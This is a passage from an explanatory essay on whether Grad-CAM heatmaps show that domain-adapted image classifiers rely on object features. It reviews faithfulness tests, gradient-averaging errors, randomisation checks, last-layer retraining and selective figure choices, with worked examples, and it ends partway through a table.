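Running the tests before using the maps makes the maps much less risky as evidence, because the tests have already shown that the detectors fail and the maps only show what the failures look like. The maps also can't be judged by whether they highlight the object, since traces of an image generator could be anywhere in a picture.

Even so, the maps may add little information beyond the scores. In some networks, as the earlier worked example showed, the map's total follows the class score. In such a network, an image that the detector mistakes for human work will tend to have a weak map for the class "AI-generated", because its score for that class is low. Comparing the strength of maps also makes sense only if they are on a common scale.

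### The argument in four premises

Authors seldom write out the whole argument from a pair of heatmaps to robustness. A full version needs four premises:

1. The map shows what the model used to reach its score.
2. The difference between the maps from before and after is due to adaptation.
3. If the evidence lies on the object, the model's features are invariant across domains.
4. If the features are invariant, the model is robust to distribution shift.

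The heatmaps support the conclusion only if all four hold. If one fails, the model may still be robust, but the evidence for that must come from elsewhere, such as a test on new domains.

The first two premises concern the heatmaps. A map could be wrong about what the model used. It could also be right but differ from the earlier map because of a new architecture or ordinary variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues compare CAMO with a rival, so the second premise must be that the maps differ because of the components meant to make the features invariant.

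The third premise goes from a location in one picture to a property of features across many pictures. In the CADTrans paper, Shao and colleagues add the requirement of a small error on the source domain to the usual condition,

P(features | source) = P(features | target).

The few heatmaps that fit in a figure do not show a distribution. To infer this equation from them, a reader has to assume that the object looks the same across domains and that the background is what changes. This is plausible for birds on new backgrounds but much less so for photographs and sketches, where the object's appearance changes.

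The fourth premise is also stronger than it looks. Ma and colleagues assume it in their causal model, where the label depends only on X_c and on noise unrelated to the type of disaster. Under this assumption, a classifier that has found X_c can use the same rule everywhere. But adversarial training can't guarantee that the features it produces are the causal ones. Ma and colleagues' tests on unseen types of disaster are direct evidence of robustness and don't depend on the heatmaps.

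### The case for using heatmaps

Heatmaps can still be useful evidence because they sometimes reveal a background shortcut, such as the water in Waterbirds, that does not show up in source-domain accuracy. Backgrounds also often differ between domains. In Office-31, for example, the Amazon pictures are clean, while the webcam pictures have cluttered backgrounds and uneven lighting. Shao, Zhang and Wang suspect that such clutter interferes with adaptation.

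Heatmaps also take little compute and need no labels. This matters in domain adaptation, where the target pictures are unlabelled and measuring accuracy on them requires paying people to label some. An engineer who looks at 50 heatmaps may notice that the model keeps responding to a watermark, and can then decide whether it's worth labelling pictures to investigate.

Because Grad-CAM maps are specific to a class, they can also help explain individual errors. If a model mistakes a truck for a bus, an engineer can draw the bus and truck maps for the same photograph. A bus map strongest on a row of windows suggests a different problem from one strongest on the street.

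Bayes' rule shows how much a map can contribute. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that an adapted bird classifier still relies on the water and that it has stopped doing so. Suppose also that a classifier that has stopped would produce a map mostly on the bird 80% of the time, and one that still relies on the water would do so 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing a map on the bird, the reader should put the odds at

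0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1

that the classifier has stopped using the water, which is a probability of 80%. This is a substantial change of opinion from one cheap picture, though ten similar pictures would not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

The same calculation also shows when a map is uninformative. Suppose the question is whether the classifier uses the bird's shape or the texture of its feathers. In either case, the map might fall on the bird 80% of the time. The ratio would then be 1, and the map should not change the reader's mind. A heatmap can therefore be good evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the background without helping to determine whether it uses shape or texture.

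The most charitable reading of the adaptation papers considers the heatmaps together with the other results. Accuracy on the target domain went up, the features of the two domains moved closer together, and the maps moved onto the object. If the model had stopped relying on the background, that would explain all three. Most of the papers report all three results, and Ma and colleagues call their heatmaps only additional evidence. Other explanations also fit, though. A model that has learned what the objects look like in the target domain would also become more accurate there and might well have better-placed maps, but it need not do any better in a third domain.

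### Doctors and nurses

The best-known example of a heatmap that exposed a real fault comes from the original Grad-CAM paper of 2016. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a classifier that could tell doctors from nurses, so they took VGG-16, a network that already recognised everyday objects, and fine-tuned it on the top 250 pictures for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out pictures from the same search, but it was right only 82% of the time on a test set balanced between men and women in both classes.

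Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on people's faces and hairstyles. The network also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the test set rose to 90%. In the examples they printed, the new maps highlighted a white coat and stethoscope for a doctor and short sleeves for a nurse.

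Gender was also only part of what the first network used. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on (78% + 93%) / 2 = 85.5% of the search results, but on only 50% of a gender-balanced test set. The network scored 82% on such a set, so it must have picked up other useful cues. Someone who saw only the maps that highlighted faces could easily have concluded that it had learned only gender.

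The heatmaps led Selvaraju and colleagues to suspect a gender bias. Someone who already suspected it could have found it by calculating accuracy separately for men and women, but the maps can help people who don't yet know what to suspect. However, the maps could not establish that the model was using gender, because a face also carries information about age, expression and make-up, and a map highlighting the face is compatible with the use of any of these.

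Other evidence confirmed the explanation. The count of men and women showed that gender predicted the label in the training data, and the errors had the pattern that a gender shortcut would produce. Changing the data then improved results on a test set where gender did not help predict the label. The experiment was not perfect, because the new pictures may also have differed from the old ones in other ways, such as clothing or setting. But it tested a specific explanation, which would have failed if accuracy had stayed at 82%, even if the maps had looked better.

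Papers on domain adaptation generally report heatmaps and improved accuracy but no evidence connecting the two. In the calculator example, the source-only map covered the background, which suggests that the source-only model relied on the background and that CADTrans does not. One could test this by pasting cut-out calculators onto different backgrounds and counting how often each model's prediction changes. If the explanation is right, the source-only model's prediction should change much more often.

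Accuracy on the target domain can't replace such a test, because it can rise for many reasons. DPTM greatly improves accuracy on Office-Home, from 62.2% to 91.2%, but that dataset contains artwork and clip art as well as photographs. The source-only model may have failed on many of these pictures because the objects looked unfamiliar, regardless of the background.

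## Does the map show what the model used?

The argument from heatmaps to robustness first assumes that a Grad-CAM map shows what the model used to reach its score. A map that does this is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". Whether a Grad-CAM map is faithful depends on the network's design and on the layer the feature maps come from. Simple algebra gives a good guarantee of faithfulness for an ordinary ResNet when the feature maps come from its last layer. In some other networks, Grad-CAM can highlight parts of a picture that had no effect on the score.

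### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness differs from localisation, which is how well a map matches a region that a person has marked, usually the object. If a Waterbirds classifier uses only the water, a map that highlights the water is faithful but badly localised. Highlighting the bird instead would improve localisation but misrepresent what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin (2020) likewise argue in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that a good explanation of a network that recognises trains by their tracks has to highlight the tracks.

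They therefore object to the common practice of grading explanation methods by intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. A high IoU indicates a faithful map only if the network used the object, which is what people draw maps to find out.

IoU can help to assess a network once the method that produces the maps is known to be faithful. Draelos and Carin tested two networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The maps they could prove faithful had an average IoU of only about 29%, so they infer that the networks partly used the background. This doesn't quite follow, because a network that recognises dogs by their faces would also have a low IoU without using any background.

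Brain scans provide a possible example of a map that localises a tumour poorly but correctly shows what the model used. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, trained a network that identified types of brain tumour with 97.9% accuracy. They scored each map by dividing the share of its total that fell inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map would score 1. Grad-CAM's median score was 3.0 for meningiomas but only 1.3 for gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour were of similar size. Gliomas have indistinct edges and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the swelling, which lies outside the outline that doctors drew. If so, the maps scored low on gliomas because they correctly highlighted the swelling.

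### The error from averaging gradients

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients across positions, which causes an error when the rest of the network treats those positions differently. For example, a channel might have an activation of 3 at two positions, one on the object and one on the background. If the head uses only the value at the object, with weight 1, the score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3.

| | Object | Background |
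|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM: activation × gradient at that position | 3 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM attributes half of the score to a background that contributed nothing. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies before averaging can blur the difference:

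H(i, j) = max(Σₖ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j), 0).

The error can be larger. Suppose the activations are 1 on the object and 5 on the background, with the same gradients of 1 and 0. The score is 1 and comes entirely from the object, but the Grad-CAM values are 0.5 and 2.5, so the background is five times as bright as the object. Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If both activations are 3 and the gradients are 3 on the object and −1 on the background, the background lowers the score by 3. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions the value 3.

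Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network in which one fully connected layer reads the last feature maps. The score of such a network is

S(c) = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + b,

with a separate weight for every channel and position and a constant b. The gradient at a position is simply the weight there, so multiplying it by the activation gives that position's contribution to the score. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither method has this guarantee.

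Grad-CAM's averaging error can make its maps more appealing. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because otherwise the two methods would have given the same maps. Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU on both networks (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet), although only HiResCAM was exact. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers the two ResNet maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs and asked which focused on the object. In 18 of the 20 classes, the workers chose Grad-CAM more often. For sofas, they chose it 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

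In evaluating CADTrans, Shao and colleagues treat a map as better when it covers more of the object. This standard is a problem in a network with position-dependent gradients, because part of the extra coverage may come from Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients across positions.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the error. Put the gradients in a table G, with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces G with a table W in which every entry of a column is that column's average. If the activations then change by a small amount ΔA, an estimate of the change in the score based on W is wrong by at most

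‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example from the table above, ‖G − W‖ is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the background activation rises by 0.1, the limit is 0.071. The actual error is 0.05, because Grad-CAM's weight implies that the score will rise by 0.05 and it doesn't change at all. The limit is zero if each channel's gradient is the same everywhere.

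### When averaging is harmless

Global average pooling makes the gradients equal in this way. Suppose the head receives only the channel means, so that the score is some function F of them:

S(c) = F(m₁, m₂, …), with mₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

By the chain rule,

∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) · ∂F/∂mₖ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i or j, so the average gradient equals the gradient at each position, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. This is true for any differentiable F, even with hidden layers between the pooling and the class scores. With such layers, though, the map's values need not be shares of the score, as the earlier example with a hidden unit showed.

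A second network also has activations of 3 and 3, but it averages them and has a head weight of 1, so its score is again 3. Both gradients are 0.5 and the Grad-CAM map is again 1.5 and 1.5, but this time the map is correct because the background supplies half of the score. The two networks have the same activations, score and map, so a reader cannot tell from the map alone whether the background mattered.

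This guarantee holds for an ordinary ResNet-50, such as the source-only model in the ARFNet comparison, if the map uses the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. ARFNet adds attention modules, so the guarantee holds for it only if the map uses features taken after the last module. Adversarial training doesn't change this, because the class score doesn't pass through the domain classifier.

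The guarantee doesn't extend to the following cases:

- VGG-16 and similar networks, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions.
- Earlier layers of a ResNet, because later filters and ReLUs come between them and the pooling.
- Vision transformers such as CADTrans, unless the head reads only an average of the patch tokens used for the map.
- Networks that outline regions, such as the one in *TCSA-UDA*, when their output depends on position.

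Even a small change of layer can matter. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which also end in pooling, but they took the values from just before the last activation function. That function's slope depends on its input, so the gradients varied by position and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different maps. An adaptation paper that claims this protection must therefore state both the network and the layer it used.

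### Maps of regions the network cannot see

The clearest demonstration of the averaging error is in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network that could not use the bottom of an image, so any highlighting there had to be a mistake by the explanation method. They restated the results in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025).

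They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. All the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the picture are zero, and the remaining weights and the filters are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

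((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖,

where the feature maps have h × w positions before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the patch of picture under the filter. This is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the lower half.

The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents false highlighting, but it can't show how much of it a trained network would produce. In a random network, each channel's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum at each position. The final ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the map's expected value is positive.

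Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's last feature maps had 14 rows, and the researchers permanently set the first dense layer's weights for the bottom 9 rows to zero. Given the receptive fields of the other 5 rows, this left a "dead zone" that could not affect the output, made up of the bottom 54 pixel rows of each 224-pixel picture, or 24% of its area. The network still classified reasonably well, giving the right class 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

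They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species mostly in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX they joined parts of two ImageNet photographs, and for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to get more natural scenes. The measure was

μ = 100 × ‖map inside the dead zone‖ / ‖whole map‖,

which should be 0. A uniform map would score about 49, the square root of the dead zone's share of the area times 100.

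| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients but have almost the same problem as Grad-CAM, because they also give each channel one weight for the whole image. Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern in the activations and ignores the class, did worse than a uniform map would.

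Grad-CAM's error was moderate. Because μ compares square roots of sums of squares, a map with a score of 22.7 has only about 5% of its squared total in the dead zone. The pictures were also chosen to provoke the error, with a second animal in the dead zone. Plain ground there would probably have activated the relevant channels less.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM produced maps that were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture could not affect the prediction. The filters that produce the 5 usable rows of the feature map take in pixels from well below those rows, so a broad band in the middle of the picture could affect the prediction but never appear in the map. HiResCAM correctly identified the cells the head used, but converting cells to pixels introduced an error. That conversion is the same in a pooled ResNet, even though the averaging is harmless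 there.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found the same weakness with a different setup. They arranged four photographs in a square and gave each its own classifier head, which had no connection to the other three photographs. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belonged to the same class. Grad-CAM maps for the top-left head highlighted both, even though the bottom-right photograph could not influence it. One of their networks was a ResNet-18, where pooling normally prevents this error. Here each head pooled only its own quarter, so the gradient was zero in the other three quarters, and averaging the gradient over the whole square caused the error. In an ordinary grid test, where all four photographs fed the same output, Grad-CAM at the last layer located the right photograph well.

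These errors were accidental, but deliberate training can also change a network's Grad-CAM maps without changing its predictions (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019, cited in Taimeskhanov et al.).

### Randomisation checks

A faithful map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this requirement. The parameter test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after its learned weights are replaced with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards. The data test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change in either test, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the comparisons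 used three similarity measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all positions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp pixel-level maps, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two failing methods as essentially edge detectors. Their maps can look convincing because an object's edges are in the picture whether or not the network has learned anything.

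Passing the checks is good evidence against the worst possibility, that Grad-CAM merely redraws the picture. But as the textbook points out, it is only a necessary condition. In the two-position example, new random gradients would change the Grad-CAM values, so the method would pass even though its original map wrongly assigned half of the score to the background. Similarly, in the networks with a dead zone, the method that highlighted the dead zone had passed the checks.

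It is also unclear why maps change when layers are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that a measure of the maps' errors rose sharply once two or three layers were random. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. The effect also depended on the method of randomisation. A map may therefore change partly because the gradients have become noisier, and such a change is weak evidence of how well the map described the trained network.

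Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the parameter test on 60 brain scans, with five random draws of the weights. When they randomised only the classifier head, the average rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.27 for HiResCAM, 1.00 for Eigen-CAM and 0.92 for LayerCAM, a method designed to show finer detail. LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 31% of the full set of test scans, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM. A method can therefore locate tumours better while depending much less on what the classifier learned.

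When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also randomised deeper layers, the results varied more between random draws than between most of the methods. They conclude that the test can identify methods that ignore the model but cannot rank those that pass.

### Covering and removing parts of the picture

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by covering one patch of the image at a time, recording how the network's score changed, and comparing those changes with each method's map. Over 2,510 images from an earlier PASCAL collection, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for the older class activation map and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

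Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Its square is about 0.065, so on a typical picture the Grad-CAM ranking accounts for only 6% or 7% of the variation in the occlusion ranking. The occlusion test itself may cause some of the disagreement. A grey square on a dog's face makes a picture unlike any in the training set, and covering one eye may have little effect while the other is visible. Even so, this result does not support the claim that a particular bright patch was important.

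Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.261, but later failed the randomisation checks. A good result on one kind of test therefore doesn't make the other unnecessary.

More recent results also favour Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took 180 PASCAL photographs, removed pixels in order of their brightness in the map, and recorded the class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The area was 0.361 for Grad-CAM, 0.341 for HiResCAM and 0.573 for Eigen-CAM. They also started from a degraded picture and restored pixels in the same order, so that a larger area was better, and the figures were 0.837, 0.854 and 0.640. On these networks, Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients, did slightly worse than HiResCAM, which does not, and much better than Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class.

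Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. They showed 54 crowd workers maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using only pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the workers' average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. This is some evidence that maps contain information about a model's quality beyond its predictions on the same pictures. But the average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone, so people can pick the better network even from maps that fail a basic test of faithfulness.

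### Five architectures on lung scans

*Seeing Isn’t Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from five networks trained on the same 1,190 lung CT images, from 110 patients, to distinguish normal, benign and malignant cases. Four were convolutional networks and one was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Their accuracies were similar, from 83% for EfficientNet-B0 to 89% for the transformer, but their maps differed. ResNet-50's maps highlighted broad areas of the lung, DenseNet-161's often highlighted the edge of the image, and EfficientNet-B0's highlighted the lesion in only some malignant cases.

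The abstract reports that Grad-CAM becomes significantly less faithful for the transformer, because attention lets distant patches influence one another. But the results describe the transformer's maps as the most precise of the five at locating malignant lesions, with an occasional error such as highlighting the background of a normal scan. Both could be true, since a map can locate a lesion precisely and still be unfaithful. The paper defines a measure of faithfulness that would help settle this, along with measures of localisation and consistency, but it reports no values for any of them and bases its conclusions on maps of ten images.

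The transformer result is weak evidence in either direction because Panboonyuen gives only the convolutional formula for Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues showed that this formula leaves several choices open when the network is a transformer.

The study is more useful for showing how hard it is to interpret a bad-looking map. Panboonyuen suspects that DenseNet-161 learned a shortcut from the edges of the scans. That would follow if the map showed what the model used, but the paper also uses such maps as evidence that Grad-CAM is unreliable. One could tell a bad model from a bad map by covering the edges and checking whether the predictions change. Maps of normal scans are also hard to judge because, without a lesion, it isn't clear what a correct map should highlight.

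### Maps for competing classes

Maps for different classes can also be very similar, which limits what they reveal about the network's choice between those classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) started with 1,000 pictures for each network, kept those it had classified correctly, and drew maps of each picture for the network's top two classes. They then measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels in one map were also among the brightest 5% in the other. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels.

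Their statistical test was lenient, since a method passed if the data showed that the median overlap was below 50%. With ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. Failing doesn't prove that the maps were identical, but for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 the reported p-value was 1, which in this one-sided test means that the overlaps were generally well above 50%.

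Grad-CAM's success on DenseNet-201 depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first applied it to the final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they moved to the normalisation layer just before pooling, where over 1,000 channels were active, Grad-CAM failed there too.

Similar maps are not necessarily unfaithful. A network's top two classes are often closely related, such as two breeds of dog, and it may use the same part of the picture for both. The ResNet-50 result is a good illustration, because a map from its last layer divides the class score correctly among positions. What the map leaves out is the comparison with other classes. Suppose a network with a pooled linear head classifies a picture of a dog on grass, and its second choice is wolf:

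| | Animal | Grass | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Wolf | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Both maps are brightest on the animal, and both are faithful to their scores. But the dog score is higher by 1.0, and 0.9 of that difference comes from the grass. Without the grass contribution to each score, the dog's lead would shrink to 0.1, and a slight change in the animal's appearance could reverse the decision. Adaptation papers usually show one map per model for one class, which here would suggest that the network's decision did not depend on the background.

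An engineer can look for such cases by mapping the difference between two class scores, which for this network would be 0.1 on the animal and 0.9 on the grass. Williamson and colleagues propose a method with a similar purpose, CASE, which removes from the gradient whatever the class shares, on average, with the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. When they removed the pixels in the brightest 5% of each map, the network's confidence fell by about as much with CASE as with Grad-CAM, so the pixels that distinguish a class from its rivals were roughly as important to the prediction as the ones Grad-CAM highlights.

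## What a difference between two maps can mean

Even if two Grad-CAM maps, one from before adaptation and one from after, both correctly show what their models used, the argument from heatmaps to robustness still depends on its second premise, that adaptation caused the difference between the maps. For the maps to be evidence of domain-invariant features, adaptation must have caused that difference by changing the features. But a map can also change because of the colour scale, the classifier head or the class the engineer picked, and two runs of the same training procedure can produce different maps.

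### The colour scale

Rescaling can make very different maps look the same. One model's map might have the values 10 and 2 in two cells and zeros elsewhere, and another's might have 0.1 and 0.02 in the same cells. Rescaling turns both into 1 and 0.2, so the printed heatmaps are identical. If both networks have pooling and a linear head, and no cell has a negative total, the first model's class score is 12 and the second's is 0.12.

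Rescaling can also make part of the picture seem to fade when its contribution hasn't changed. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the dog contributed 1.0 to the dog score and the grass 0.5. If adaptation raises the dog's contribution to 4.0 and leaves the grass at 0.5, the grass drops from half of full brightness to an eighth. The grass is now a smaller share of the total, which may be what the reader cares about. But if the score for sheep also rose by 3.0, the grass matters as much as before to the choice between dog and sheep.

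Printing both maps on one colour scale helps, but raw values from two networks are still hard to compare unless the paper also reports the scores of the leading classes. This is because multiplying all of a head's weights by ten makes every raw map ten times as large without changing any prediction.

### A new head on the same features

In the 2 × 2 example, the head's weights for dog are 1 on the dog channel and 0.5 on the grass channel. If training changes the second weight to 0, the grass disappears from the map and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Both channels still output what they did before, so any domain classifier that could use the grass channel to tell the two domains apart still can. The dog score no longer depends on the grass, which may be an improvement, but the features are no more invariant than they were.

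In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its head with one fitted to a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. They kept the rest of the network's weights frozen. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

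The method works because the frozen network already had good features for the birds. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They concluded that the problem lies mainly in how the head weights the features, and less in the features themselves.

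Chew and Wang (2026) measured how such retraining affects Grad-CAM maps in *Deep Attention Reweighting*. Each of their images had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of an object in the bottom half. The label was the object, but in training the digit usually predicted it too. They calculated the share of each map's total that fell on the object half. As a check that doesn't involve Grad-CAM, they also replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The last column of the table gives the object half's share of these changes.

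| Part retrained on 1,000 balanced images | Map on the object half | Effect of the object half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Linear head | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Two-layer head | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Attention module and linear head | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The attention module replaces global average pooling with a weighted average that can give some positions more weight than others. With this module, the maps moved almost entirely onto the object, even though the convolutional features were frozen. When Chew and Wang trained the module and head to classify the digit instead, only 2.2% of the map fell on the object half.

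The size of the change in the maps was also a poor guide to the gain in accuracy. On images whose digit contradicted the label, a new linear head raised accuracy from 67.5% to 75.6% and moved the maps by only 3.2 percentage points. The attention module moved them another 25.8 points but raised accuracy only to 79.0%.

Later work has qualified the success of last-layer retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it sometimes helps even when the groups in the retraining images are not balanced. They found that it helped mainly because the retraining images had a better balance of groups than the original training set. When the balance was the same, retraining the last layer brought no improvement. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the features of the original training images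 cluster too tightly around their class averages.

The gain may also be specific to the shortcut that the new data break. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested a version of last-layer retraining that used only training data. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on the usual test set. It fell to 50.3% when the blond men in training wore no glasses and those in the test did. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, had a similar drop, from 89.3% to 59.8%.

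These results matter for domain adaptation because target images often have a different mix of backgrounds from source images. A head trained on target images, for example with the model's own predicted labels, may rely less on the background for that reason alone. An engineer could check this with a control that freezes the backbone and adapts only the head. If the control's maps change as much as the fully adapted model's, the maps are no evidence that the features changed.

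### The choice of class

A good map for one class can accompany a wrong prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner. The alteration lowered the probability of the boxer class from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but someone comparing the boxer maps from before and after could not tell that the prediction had changed.

Conversely, the printed map can change a lot when the network barely changes. Suppose the 2 × 2 network also has a sheep class, with a head weight of 0.2 on the dog channel and 1.5 on the grass channel. Adaptation lowers the grass weight to 1.2 and changes nothing else.

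| Class | Dog cell | Grass cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before and after | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sheep, before | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Sheep, after | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The network's prediction changes from sheep to dog. If the figure shows the map for the predicted class, the bright area moves from the grass to the dog. If it shows the map for dog both times, the maps are identical. Readers therefore need to know which class each map is for and what each model predicted. Ideally, the figure would show maps for the true class and its main rival for both models.

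### The choice of pictures

A figure has room for perhaps five or ten pictures, so the choice of pictures can decide what it seems to show. Jo and colleagues extended Group DRO with a method designed to also handle changes within each group. They compared the two methods' Grad-CAM maps only on images that Group DRO got wrong and theirs got right. On Waterbirds, the new method's maps covered more of the bird, including its wings, beak and feet. On CelebA, they highlighted the hair, while Group DRO's highlighted the face or glasses. Jo and colleagues write that the maps "confirm" that their method is less prone to confounding features.

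They state the selection rule, and such pictures are useful for studying Group DRO's mistakes. But the rule would favour the new method even if the two were equally good. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of 1,000 images and make their mistakes independently. The first is then wrong and the second right on about 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90 images, and the reverse is true of about 90 others. An author can make either model look better by choosing which of these two sets to draw examples from.

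Jo and colleagues' method was more accurate under the changes they tested. On the version of CelebA with glasses, its worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for Group DRO. That result covers the whole test set and doesn't depend on the maps. A balanced figure would also include images that only Group DRO classified correctly and some on which the two methods agreed.

Chew and Wang printed a random sample of 16 test images. The sample is small, but random selection is a better rule because it prevents authors from picking the most persuasive images.

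### Measures for comparing maps

A numerical measure allows a comparison to cover thousands of images. Several common measures compare a map with a mask, which is an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object:

- Overlap with the mask is the intersection over union described earlier. It requires a threshold to decide which cells count as highlighted. For one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the map's maximum.
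- Energy in the box is the share of the map's total that falls inside the box.
- The pointing game counts a hit if the map's brightest point is on the object. The result is the number of hits divided by the number of images.

The pointing game works poorly when the object is absent, because every map has a brightest point. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore drew maps for a network's top five predictions and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% in this version, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, an older method. The threshold works only on raw values, because rescaling gives every map a maximum of 1.

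Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, proposed a measure that needs no threshold and can also compare two maps with each other. It first divides each map, or mask, by its total. If the results are P and Q, the measure is

A(P, Q) = Σᵢ PᵢQᵢ / Σᵢ ((Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2)²,

where i runs over the cells. It is 1 if P and Q are the same and 0 if they don't overlap, and multiplying either map by a constant has no effect.

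A map can change by one of the measures but not by another. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the mask covers only the top-left cell, where the dog is. Setting the head's grass weight to 0 lowers the map's value on the grass from 0.5 to 0 and leaves its value on the dog at 1.0.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
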